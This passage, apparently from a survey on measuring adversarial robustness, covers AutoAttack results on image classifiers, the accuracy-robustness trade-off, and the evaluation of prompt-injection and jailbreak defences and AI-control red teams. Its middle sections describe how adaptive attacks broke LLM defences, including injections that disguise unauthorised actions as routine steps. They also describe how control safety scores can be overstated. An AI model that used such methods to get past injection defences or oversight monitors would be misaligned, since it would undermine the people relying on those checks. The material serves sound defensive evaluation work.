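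AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 networks from recent papers. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to 0%. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from a search that used far more computation.

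AutoAttack is still a common choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks and diverse attacks. Some researchers shorten it to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of the four attacks, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. A weaker attack should raise scores, but a half-point difference could also arise if the chosen images happened to be slightly easier.

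### Scores that later attacks corrected

A new defence may stop a fixed set of attacks and no others. Croce and colleagues anticipated this and invited outsiders to submit better attacks. RobustBench's "best known" column, next to the AutoAttack score, gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained for each model.

| Defence | Network it builds on | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
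| MeanSparse, larger version | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller version | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | – | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse and the neural ODE defence are additions to networks that others had already trained to be robust. (A neural ODE is a part of a network that computes its output by solving a differential equation.) Measured with AutoAttack, the additions improved on the original networks by 1.6, 1.0 and 4.7 points. Under the stronger attacks, all three defended networks score lower than the original networks. The larger MeanSparse model's AutoAttack score of 75.28% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of its own base network. The stronger attacks lower its score to 73.10%, which puts it second.

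Ordinary methods were enough to produce these corrections. For MeanSparse, the attackers calculated the direction of each step using a smoother approximation of the part that interfered with the gradients. For the neural ODE, they also prepared altered images on the original network and gave them to the defended one.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Its robust accuracy was originally reported as 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reached 7.40%, mainly by running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one. An evaluation of a different network with the same defence reached 0.16%. Because of this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

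The two columns agree for most of the leaderboard's 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks and differ by more than a point for only four. This is good evidence that AutoAttack is reliable on ordinary networks with robust training, though the columns also agree when nobody has tried a stronger attack. RobustBench's admission rules also exclude several kinds of defence known to confuse standard attacks.

### A record of broken defences

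An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. The corrections above are mild examples, and there have been many harsher ones. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The following year, with Anish Athalye, they showed that many defences only obscured the gradients. Carlini and colleagues published their checklist for evaluations in 2019, hoping to prevent such failures, but Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow it could get the evaluation wrong. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and others broke several defences whose authors had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

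Incentives probably contribute to this. The inventors of a defence are usually the first to test it, and they have to switch from making it work to making it fail. Outsiders have little reason to check. Carlini and colleagues counted one paper re-evaluating old defences for every ten proposing new ones, and in one such re-evaluation, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

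When researchers began building defences for language models, they went back to weaker tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The researchers who proposed these defences had mostly tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that they had not adapted to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

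| Kind of defence | Defences | Attack success in the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden test of the input or the agent | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case, 95% |

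Fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues suggest that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Knowledge of the defence raised the attack's success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

The 12 defences are not a random sample, the researchers picked the attack they thought most promising for each, and they used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table is not a sound basis for ranking them. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. A rate of 96% therefore means that a determined attacker nearly always gets through eventually, though a casual one may fail on most tries.

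Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. On a selected set of cases, the people together succeeded in 100% and an automated search in 69%. Because the first figure pools the efforts of the whole crowd, it does not show that a typical person beats the program. Still, the automated search missed attacks on nearly a third of the cases, and a test that used only the program would have counted the defences as robust on those cases. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial changes far better than people do.

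### Defences that held up better

Defences did better in two evaluations from 2026. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) described a way to train a language model to ignore prompt injections. The researchers compared it with Meta-SecAlign, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken, by applying both to Qwen3.6-27B. Their main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against tool-using agents, with their own reproduction of the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*.

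| Training | Success of fixed attacks | Success of the adaptive attack within 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

With fixed attacks, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO look about equally good. Under the adaptive attack, Meta-SecAlign is barely better than no defence, but SecPO stops about nine attacks in ten. Chen and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on a separate set of instruction-following tasks, and the most successful succeeded 13.3% of the time against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

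This is much stronger evidence than the near-zero rates of earlier papers, although it is still an upper bound on security. The adaptive AgentDojo test covered 80 tasks, so 8.8% is seven successes. Chen and colleagues, who invented the defence, also ran the tests. They trained the model against one search-based attack and tested it mostly against related attacks, along with one that trains its own attacking model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the AgentDojo injections, and it is older than some of the models they used elsewhere in the paper. The successful attacks often passed off an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. People are good at this, but no crowd of human attackers took part. Chen and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may defeat the model.

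The other evaluation tests Progent, a defence that runs outside the model and checks every action the agent tries to take against a set of permissions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, measured an average attack success rate of 25.8% without the defence and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack specifically for Progent, and that attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

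An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is a bad sign for the attack. Somebody who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack, so the best adaptive attack must succeed at least as often. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the harmful request as routine, which they did to get it past Progent, also made the agent less likely to act on it. Their results for each application make the point more clearly:

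| Application | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An attacker who used the better of the two attacks for each application would average a 4.8% success rate, higher than either published average. Choosing the better attack for each case could raise the rate further. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the attacks failed there even without it, and they lower all the averages. For banking and Slack alone, Progent reduced the standard attack's success rate from about 39% to about 6%.

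Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge the study's other limitations. The agent was a small model with 7 billion parameters, they tried only one hand-written attack, they used eight user tasks per application, and the defence considerably reduced how much work the agent completed. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. Running everything three times showed that the numbers were repeatable, but the attack was still weak. They conclude that the result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat but doesn't establish it, which is about as much as the data can support.

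### Testing the attacks

A robustness score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, so the attacks need testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack had the same query limit, which counted both passes that compute an output and passes that compute a gradient.

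AttackBench draws a robustness-perturbation curve for each attack on each network. It then combines all the attacks on a network into one curve, which shows the lowest robust accuracy they achieved together at every budget. An attack's local optimality depends on the area between its own curve and the combined one, rescaled so that 1 means the two coincide. Its global optimality is the average of its local optimality over all the networks. The Defense Optimality Index mirrors this construction, using the best defence for each image as the standard of comparison.

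Auto-PGD, the version of projected gradient descent in AutoAttack, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one public software library and 26% in another. The difference came from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. So readers can't tell whether a test was any good just from knowing that it used Auto-PGD.

AttackBench compares attacks only with each other. If all 102 miss the same weakness, the combined curve misses it too, and an attack could score 100% without finding anything close to the smallest change. Even the attack with the highest average across the nine networks may fail against a new defence.

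Testers can also look for warning signs in their own results. Carlini and colleagues compiled a long list, and the following are the most telling:

- **An unlimited budget does not bring success to 100%.** No defence can hold without limits on the attacker, so any failure is the attack's fault.
- **A larger budget lowers the success rate,** as happened with one of the paper-ballot classifiers.
- **An attack without gradients beats one with them.** Full knowledge of the network includes everything the other attacker has, so the gradients are probably misleading.
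- **Many small steps do worse than one big step.**
- **Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate.** The search stopped too early. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 100 to 1,000 steps are generally enough at a budget of 8/255, but in some cases attackers have needed a million.
- **Random noise finds errors that the attack missed.** Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random tries per image.
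- **The attack fails even after the tester removes the defence.** It would probably fail against any defence.
- **The adaptive attack does no better than a standard one,** as in the Progent evaluation.

The signs can be evidence that an attack is weak, but not that it is strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass every item on their list, and that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy all of them.

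### The red team's score is also an upper bound

In AI control, the red team has the job that the attack has in image research. Write Π for all the policies that the model would be able to carry out, and $\pi_{\text{red}}$ for the one the red team settled on. If $\pi_{\text{red}}$ belongs to Π, then

$$1-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}P(\text{failure}\mid\pi)\;\le\;1-P(\text{failure}\mid\pi_{\text{red}})$$

The right-hand side is the published safety figure, apart from random error due to the limited number of runs. A more skilful or patient red team could lower this figure but not raise it.

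The condition about Π has no counterpart in image research, where anyone can check that a change is within the budget. A human red team may think of a plan that the model could never have come up with or carried out, which could make the score lower than the model's real safety. The score can also be too high if the red team missed something. Only a score that is too high is dangerous, which is a reason to give the red team every advantage and accept a score that may be somewhat too low.

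Control has no certificate that guarantees a minimum safety score. A proof about images starts from an exact description of everything the attacker may do, and nobody can describe "every policy this model is competent to carry out" that exactly. The closest substitute is an argument based on how the model is deployed. Suppose people inspect a random 20% of the model's actions before they take effect, the model can't tell which, and the inspectors never miss an attack. Then any policy has at least a 20% chance of being caught on its first attempt, so safety is at least 20. But this minimum is low, and it depends on the inspectors never missing an attack, which the company could establish only by having a red team try to fool them.

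Most of the checks on attacks carry over in some form. The easiest is to run the red-team policy again with the safety measures switched off, when it should cause the failure nearly every time. If it succeeds in only 30% of runs, a safety score of 90 with the measures on is mostly due to a weak attack. The workspace results for Progent show this problem, and they would have looked like perfect security without the undefended runs for comparison.

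Testers can also plant a weakness in the safety measures and see whether the red team finds it. If the team misses it, they have probably missed other weaknesses too. This is like trying a new attack on a defence that is known to be broken.

For a red team, the equivalent of doubling the steps is allowing more time. The team records its best result after one, two and four weeks, and the testers plot safety against time spent. If the safety score is still falling at the end, the published figure depends more on the deadline than on the deployment. A flat line is better, but it may only mean that this team has run out of ideas. A second team that starts from scratch helps guard against this, as does combining people with automated search. Automated search missed many attacks in the competition that Nasr and colleagues held.

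Giving the red team more knowledge should never help the defence. If a red team that has read the reviewer's instructions does worse than one that has not, the informed team should go back to the uninformed team's simpler policy, and the testers should report the lower of the two safety scores.

The rule of taking the worst result for each image doesn't apply directly to red-team policies. Suppose that one policy causes the failure in 10% of situations and another does so in a different 10%. If these were two attacks on an image classifier, the combined success rate would be 20%. But a deployed model may get only one attempt, so using the combined rate would assume that it can always pick the policy that will succeed. The fair figure is 10% if the model can't tell the situations apart and 20% if it can do so perfectly. The red team can test this by building a policy that tries to choose between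 the two.

Comparing attacks with and without gradients is of little use in control, at least when the red team works by writing plans and instructions. Losing this check matters because the check is automatic and takes little effort, and on images it exposed the inflated score of k-winners-take-all. Testers in control have to find out by other means whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because the attacker was weak.

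## Measuring the accuracy that robustness costs

A defence that makes an image classifier harder to fool usually makes it worse on ordinary images. In the most common defence, adversarial training, the trainer alters images at every step to fool the network, then adjusts the network to classify them correctly. Each trained network is an operating point on a chart of clean accuracy (horizontal) and robust accuracy (vertical), much like one setting of a control deployment on a chart of usefulness and safety. Researchers disagree about why no network gets close to 100% on both axes, and whether one could.

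### One strong clue or many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a small task in which no classifier can do very well on both. Each input has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and a list of numbers called features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability }0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability }0.05\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

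The first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

If η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the shift at 0.03, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only this average therefore exceeds the 95% available from the strong feature.

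Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Moving each weak feature that far away from the label puts the average 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit for every classifier on this task, however it combines the features:

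$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,(1-\text{clean accuracy})=19\times\text{clean error}$$

The limit comes from inputs on which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. In clean data, this nearly always means that the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, while under attack it nearly always means that the attacker has reversed the weak features and the strong one is right, which happens 95% of the time. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so if it follows the strong feature, it gets 19 attacked inputs right for every clean input it gets wrong.

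A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. These limits form an exact trade-off curve, on which each percentage point of clean accuracy given up raises the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points, until both are 95%.

More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of how the inputs are generated. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result in another simplified setting, where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

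An invented task shows only that such a trade-off can exist. Tsipras and colleagues therefore trained networks on increasingly large sets of real images. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. With more examples the benefit shrank, and eventually the ordinary networks had higher clean accuracy than the robust ones. If a shortage of data fully explained this gap, one would expect more data to narrow it.

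### The weight in TRADES

TRADES, a training method from 2019, has a setting that moves a network along the trade-off. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of images the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right, but which lie so close to the decision boundary (where its answer changes) that a permitted change can push them across. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the natural error was 63 images and the boundary error 200. The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

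$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $f(x)$ is the network's full set of class probabilities. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the network's output when an attacker alters the image, whether or not the original output was right. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts.

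Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a toy example in which a line is divided into stripes of width ε, with labels that alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right without an attack and always wrong under one, because the attack can always move an input into the next stripe. A classifier that labels everything positive is right half the time in both cases. TRADES approaches the first classifier when its weight is near zero and the second when the weight is very large, because an attack can't change a constant output.

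On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255) and an attack of 20 steps, the method gave these results:

| Network | Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
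| ResNet-18 | 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

(WideResNets are a common family of image networks, and the two numbers give their depth and width.) AutoAttack has since lowered the 56.61% to 53.08%, and newer networks are far better on both measures, but the shape of the curve is still informative. On the larger network, raising the weight from 1 to 6 gained about two points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. On the smaller one, the step from 0.1 to 0.2 gained more than six points for each point lost, while the step from 4 to 5 gained only a third of a point. The tradeoff also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

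Each row of the table took a separate training run. Having to train again for each setting may be one reason why papers on image defences tend to report a single pair of scores. In a control deployment, by contrast, a company can often change the setting, such as a threshold for sending an action to a human reviewer, while the system is running.

### The case against an unavoidable trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off comes from the training methods. They measured the distance between images of different classes in the infinity norm. The closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212 apart, about seven times the usual budget. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094, three times the budget, after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy images.

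They then prove that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every change up to size $r$. The classifier picks whichever class is nearest. An altered image has moved at most $r$ from its own class, so it is still at least $r$ from every other class. The proof doesn't apply to Tsipras's task because its bell curves extend without limit, so the two classes overlap. Yang and colleagues consider such overlap unrealistic for photographs.

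Yang and colleagues' proof is sound, but their measurements can't show that photographs differ from Tsipras's task. Two inputs from that task nearly always differ a lot in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features. By a rough calculation, the closest pair with different labels in a sample of 50,000 would be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs from the same source. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation within a dataset doesn't guarantee perfect scores on the distribution the data came from.

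A developer could not implement the nearest-class rule, because nobody has every possible image of a class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image may be far from the other classes and even farther from the known examples of its own class.

Their training experiments are better evidence. An adversarially trained network scored 99.84% clean and about 93% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images, but 83.51% and 43.51% on the test images. The network was evidently large enough to be accurate and robust at once, but it didn't carry this over to new images. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, a TRADES network improved from 91.85% to 94.10% clean accuracy and from 54.37% to 62.41% robust accuracy. Since both scores rose, the original network can't have been at the limit of what the task allows.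 On CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

Extra data has made a larger difference. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels additional images and the robust network trains on them too. More recent work often uses synthetic images. RobustBench lists one 2024 method, Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss, both with and without them:

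| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |

The second network is slightly shallower, so its size doesn't explain the improvement. Tsipras and colleagues saw the gap appear as they added data, but they used no more data than the standard datasets contain, and the set of synthetic images is far larger than that.

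Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, also attribute the loss of clean accuracy to training. They found that weakening the attacks on training images near the decision boundary raised clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Compared with standard adversarial training, their full method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. These gains of about one point each support their explanation but leave most of the gap unexplained.

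A theoretical argument also suggests that a flexible enough classifier need not lose much accuracy. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider tasks with two classes in which the classifier may draw any boundary. They prove that the best robust boundary is within a constant times √ε of the most accurate boundary, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. This limits how far the boundary moves, but the number of extra errors depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries. For finite data, the proof also needs more than $(1/\varepsilon)^{1.5d}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of values in an input. For CIFAR-10 at its usual budget, this number has about 7,000 digits.

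Better training and more data have clearly moved the whole curve outwards, so much of the early loss of accuracy was not inherent to the task. Neither the invented task nor the distances between images can settle whether the remaining loss could disappear on real photographs.

### Choosing a model to compare with

Papers on defences rarely give the clean accuracy of a comparable undefended network. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected reference scores for all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards and calculated the gaps. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, with the number of exact matches in brackets. (CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

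| Leaderboard | Models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity norm, 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm, 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, infinity norm, 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, infinity norm, 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

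Some captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. For example, one caption puts every defended CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.49%. The tables are more reliable because they are consistent with RobustBench's own figures.

On the first leaderboard, the 12.01-point loss in accuracy shrinks by more than a third when the reference classifier has a similar architecture to the robust one. This smaller figure is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to the defence itself. It is also the closer counterpart to usefulness in AI control, where testers compare a deployment with the same model without safety measures. The larger figure is relevant to a company that could use any classifier and wants to know how much accuracy it would give up by insisting on a robust one.

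Neither average describes the best defences available, because the 98 models date from 2018 to 2024 and include the certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy, which alone adds about 0.4 points to the average gap. The ten most robust models are on average 5.85 points behind the best ordinary model. The most robust model, with 93.68% clean accuracy, is 5.82 points behind the best ordinary model but only 1.10 behind the undefended WideResNet that RobustBench lists. The 1.10 points may understate the accuracy lost to robustness, because the most robust model is larger than that WideResNet and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same images, might well be more accurate than the WideResNet.

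The matched comparison also has a weakness, because only 90 of its 184 matches are exact. For the other 94, Bunzel found no published score for the architecture and used the score of a related architecture, called a proxy. For instance, Bunzel gives WideResNet-70-16 the 95.34% score of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The larger network would probably score higher, so this proxy probably understates the accuracy lost to robustness. Under the 2-norm, the proxy even makes the most robust model appear 0.17 points more accurate than its undefended equivalent.

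One of the CIFAR-100 comparisons seems to use a proxy's CIFAR-10 score by mistake. Bunzel reports that a defended WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a reference score of 95.34%, the proxy's score on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* gives 80.75% on CIFAR-100 for the comparable WideResNet-28-10, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average gap of 17.47 points is therefore probably too high. The 13.96 figure from exact matches avoids this problem but covers only ten of the 38 models.

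The scores for the best ordinary models come from public leaderboards that have since been trimmed, with only 20 to 22 entries for each CIFAR dataset. As a result, *VanillaBench* lists 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 score up to 2018, although it also lists a 2016 network at 96.0%. Bunzel acknowledges the trimming and the proxies, and recommends that researchers train defended and undefended versions of the same network under the same conditions. This takes more computation, but it is the only one of these comparisons that isolates the effect of the defence.

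### What a single ranking leaves out

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, so a model gets no credit for higher clean accuracy. The effect is easiest to see with MixedNUTS, a defence that combines an accurate network with a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the two networks' class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{accurate}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1$$

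The method relies on robust networks being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues first increase this difference with a formula, and set the accurate network's confidence in its chosen class to 100%. When the robust network misclassifies an ordinary image, its low confidence lets the accurate network's choice determine the result. Under attack, the accurate network is usually wrong, but the robust network's first choice determines the result if it leads the second by at least (1 − α)/α, which is 25 percentage points when α = 0.8.

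Bai and colleagues choose the settings that maximise clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a set minimum. The owner can adjust the balance later without retraining either network, so MixedNUTS is much closer than TRADES to a control measure with a movable threshold.

| Dataset and model | Clean | Robust | Rank | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1 | 83.70 | 82.50 |
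| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 6 | 82.45 | 80.48 |
| CIFAR-100, leader | 75.22% | 42.66% | 1 | 58.94 | 54.44 |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 3 | 62.44 | 55.62 |

MixedNUTS ranks third on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, although it is nearly eight points more accurate than the leader on clean images and less than one point behind on robust accuracy. The choice is harder on CIFAR-10, because MixedNUTS gains 1.51 points of clean accuracy but loses 4.00 points of robust accuracy.

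Which model is better depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that a share $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker who always finds a damaging change if one exists. The model's overall accuracy is then

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

Ranking by robust accuracy amounts to setting $q$ to 1, as if every input were an attack. A plain average sets it to one half. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS gets more inputs right than the leader if fewer than 27% are attacks. On CIFAR-100 it does so up to 90%. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will mostly come across regular street signs, so the realistic share may be far below either figure. (An error that an attacker causes may also do more harm than an ordinary one. If 1% of inputs were attacks, it would have to be about 37 times as costly before the CIFAR-10 leader became the better choice.)

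Wang and colleagues compare methods by the plain average of clean and robust accuracy and also by the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two scores divided by their sum. The two averages can rank methods differently. On CIFAR-10, KD+SWA has 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust accuracy, while RPAT has 82.27% and 50.75%. KD+SWA has the higher plain average, 66.94 against 66.51, but RPAT has the higher harmonic mean, 62.78 against 62.56, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score. For models like these, one point of robust accuracy counts as much as about 2.8 points of clean accuracy. This ratio differs from model to model, and there is no obvious reason why a user should weigh the two accuracies by it.

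A version of Wang's own method, with 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% robust accuracy, comes first on both averages. It beats RPAT on both scores, so it ranks higher however the two are weighted. Its lead over KD+SWA depends on the weighting, because KD+SWA is 1.30 points more accurate on clean images and would get more inputs right overall if fewer than about 42% of them were attacks.

The plain average can even be higher for a model with no robustness than for a robust one. RobustBench's undefended network, with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, averages 47.4%. The certified network, with 44.73% and 32.64%, averages 38.7%. Bunzel doesn't merge the two scores for any of the 186 models, arguing that a single number hides information. Readers who have both scores can weight them by their own estimate of how common attacks are.

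## Measuring usefulness in language-model systems

Clean accuracy works as a measure of usefulness for image classifiers because each test image has one right label and the classifier always picks a label. An agent that manages email is harder to score. Two different replies can both be good, and the agent may write a good reply but also delete the wrong message, or it may do nothing. Testers have to decide task by task what counts as success, and the score depends on which tasks they choose.

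### Task scores with and without an attack

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote the 97 user tasks in *AgentDojo* by hand for four simulated settings: office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each task has its own program that checks the agent's answer and the state of the mailbox, calendar or bank account afterwards. They chose these programs over a language-model judge because an injected instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

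An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible. Refusing is often right in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. But in a prompt injection the user's request is legitimate, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent which blocks the attack by dropping the request hasn't solved the problem.

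*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but the records showed that the agent had often put off financial actions whose details the user had left open. The researchers then added a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act. Lack of skill can also keep attack success low. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for web agents on which attackers diverted agents in up to 86% of cases but reached their final goal in only 17%. The benchmark's creators called this gap "security by incompetence".

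Testers therefore report two more figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks. It is the closest equivalent to clean accuracy, and to usefulness under the honest policy in AI control. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still solves the user's task. AI control has no equivalent, because neither of its axes measures work done under the red-team policy.

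Definitions of utility under attack differ. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects, while He and colleagues count every run in which the agent solves the task. Suppose an agent completes the user's task in 60 of 100 attacked runs, and in 15 of those it also does what the attacker wanted. Its utility under attack is 45% by the first definition and 60% by the second.

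The difference between benign utility and utility under attack can also be misleading. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which makes 629 attacked cases. Banking accounts for 16 of the 97 user tasks (16%) but 144 of the 629 attacked cases (23%). If an agent solved 90% of banking tasks and 50% of all others, and attacks never affected it, its benign utility would be 56.6% and its utility under attack 59.2%, so attacks would appear to improve its performance. *Render Before Reading* avoids this by repeating the user tasks in the attack-free runs as often as they occur in the attacked ones.

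### False alarms

Many defences work by flagging suspicious text or actions. Their false-positive rate is

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{\text{harmless items the defence flags}}{\text{all harmless items it checks}}$$

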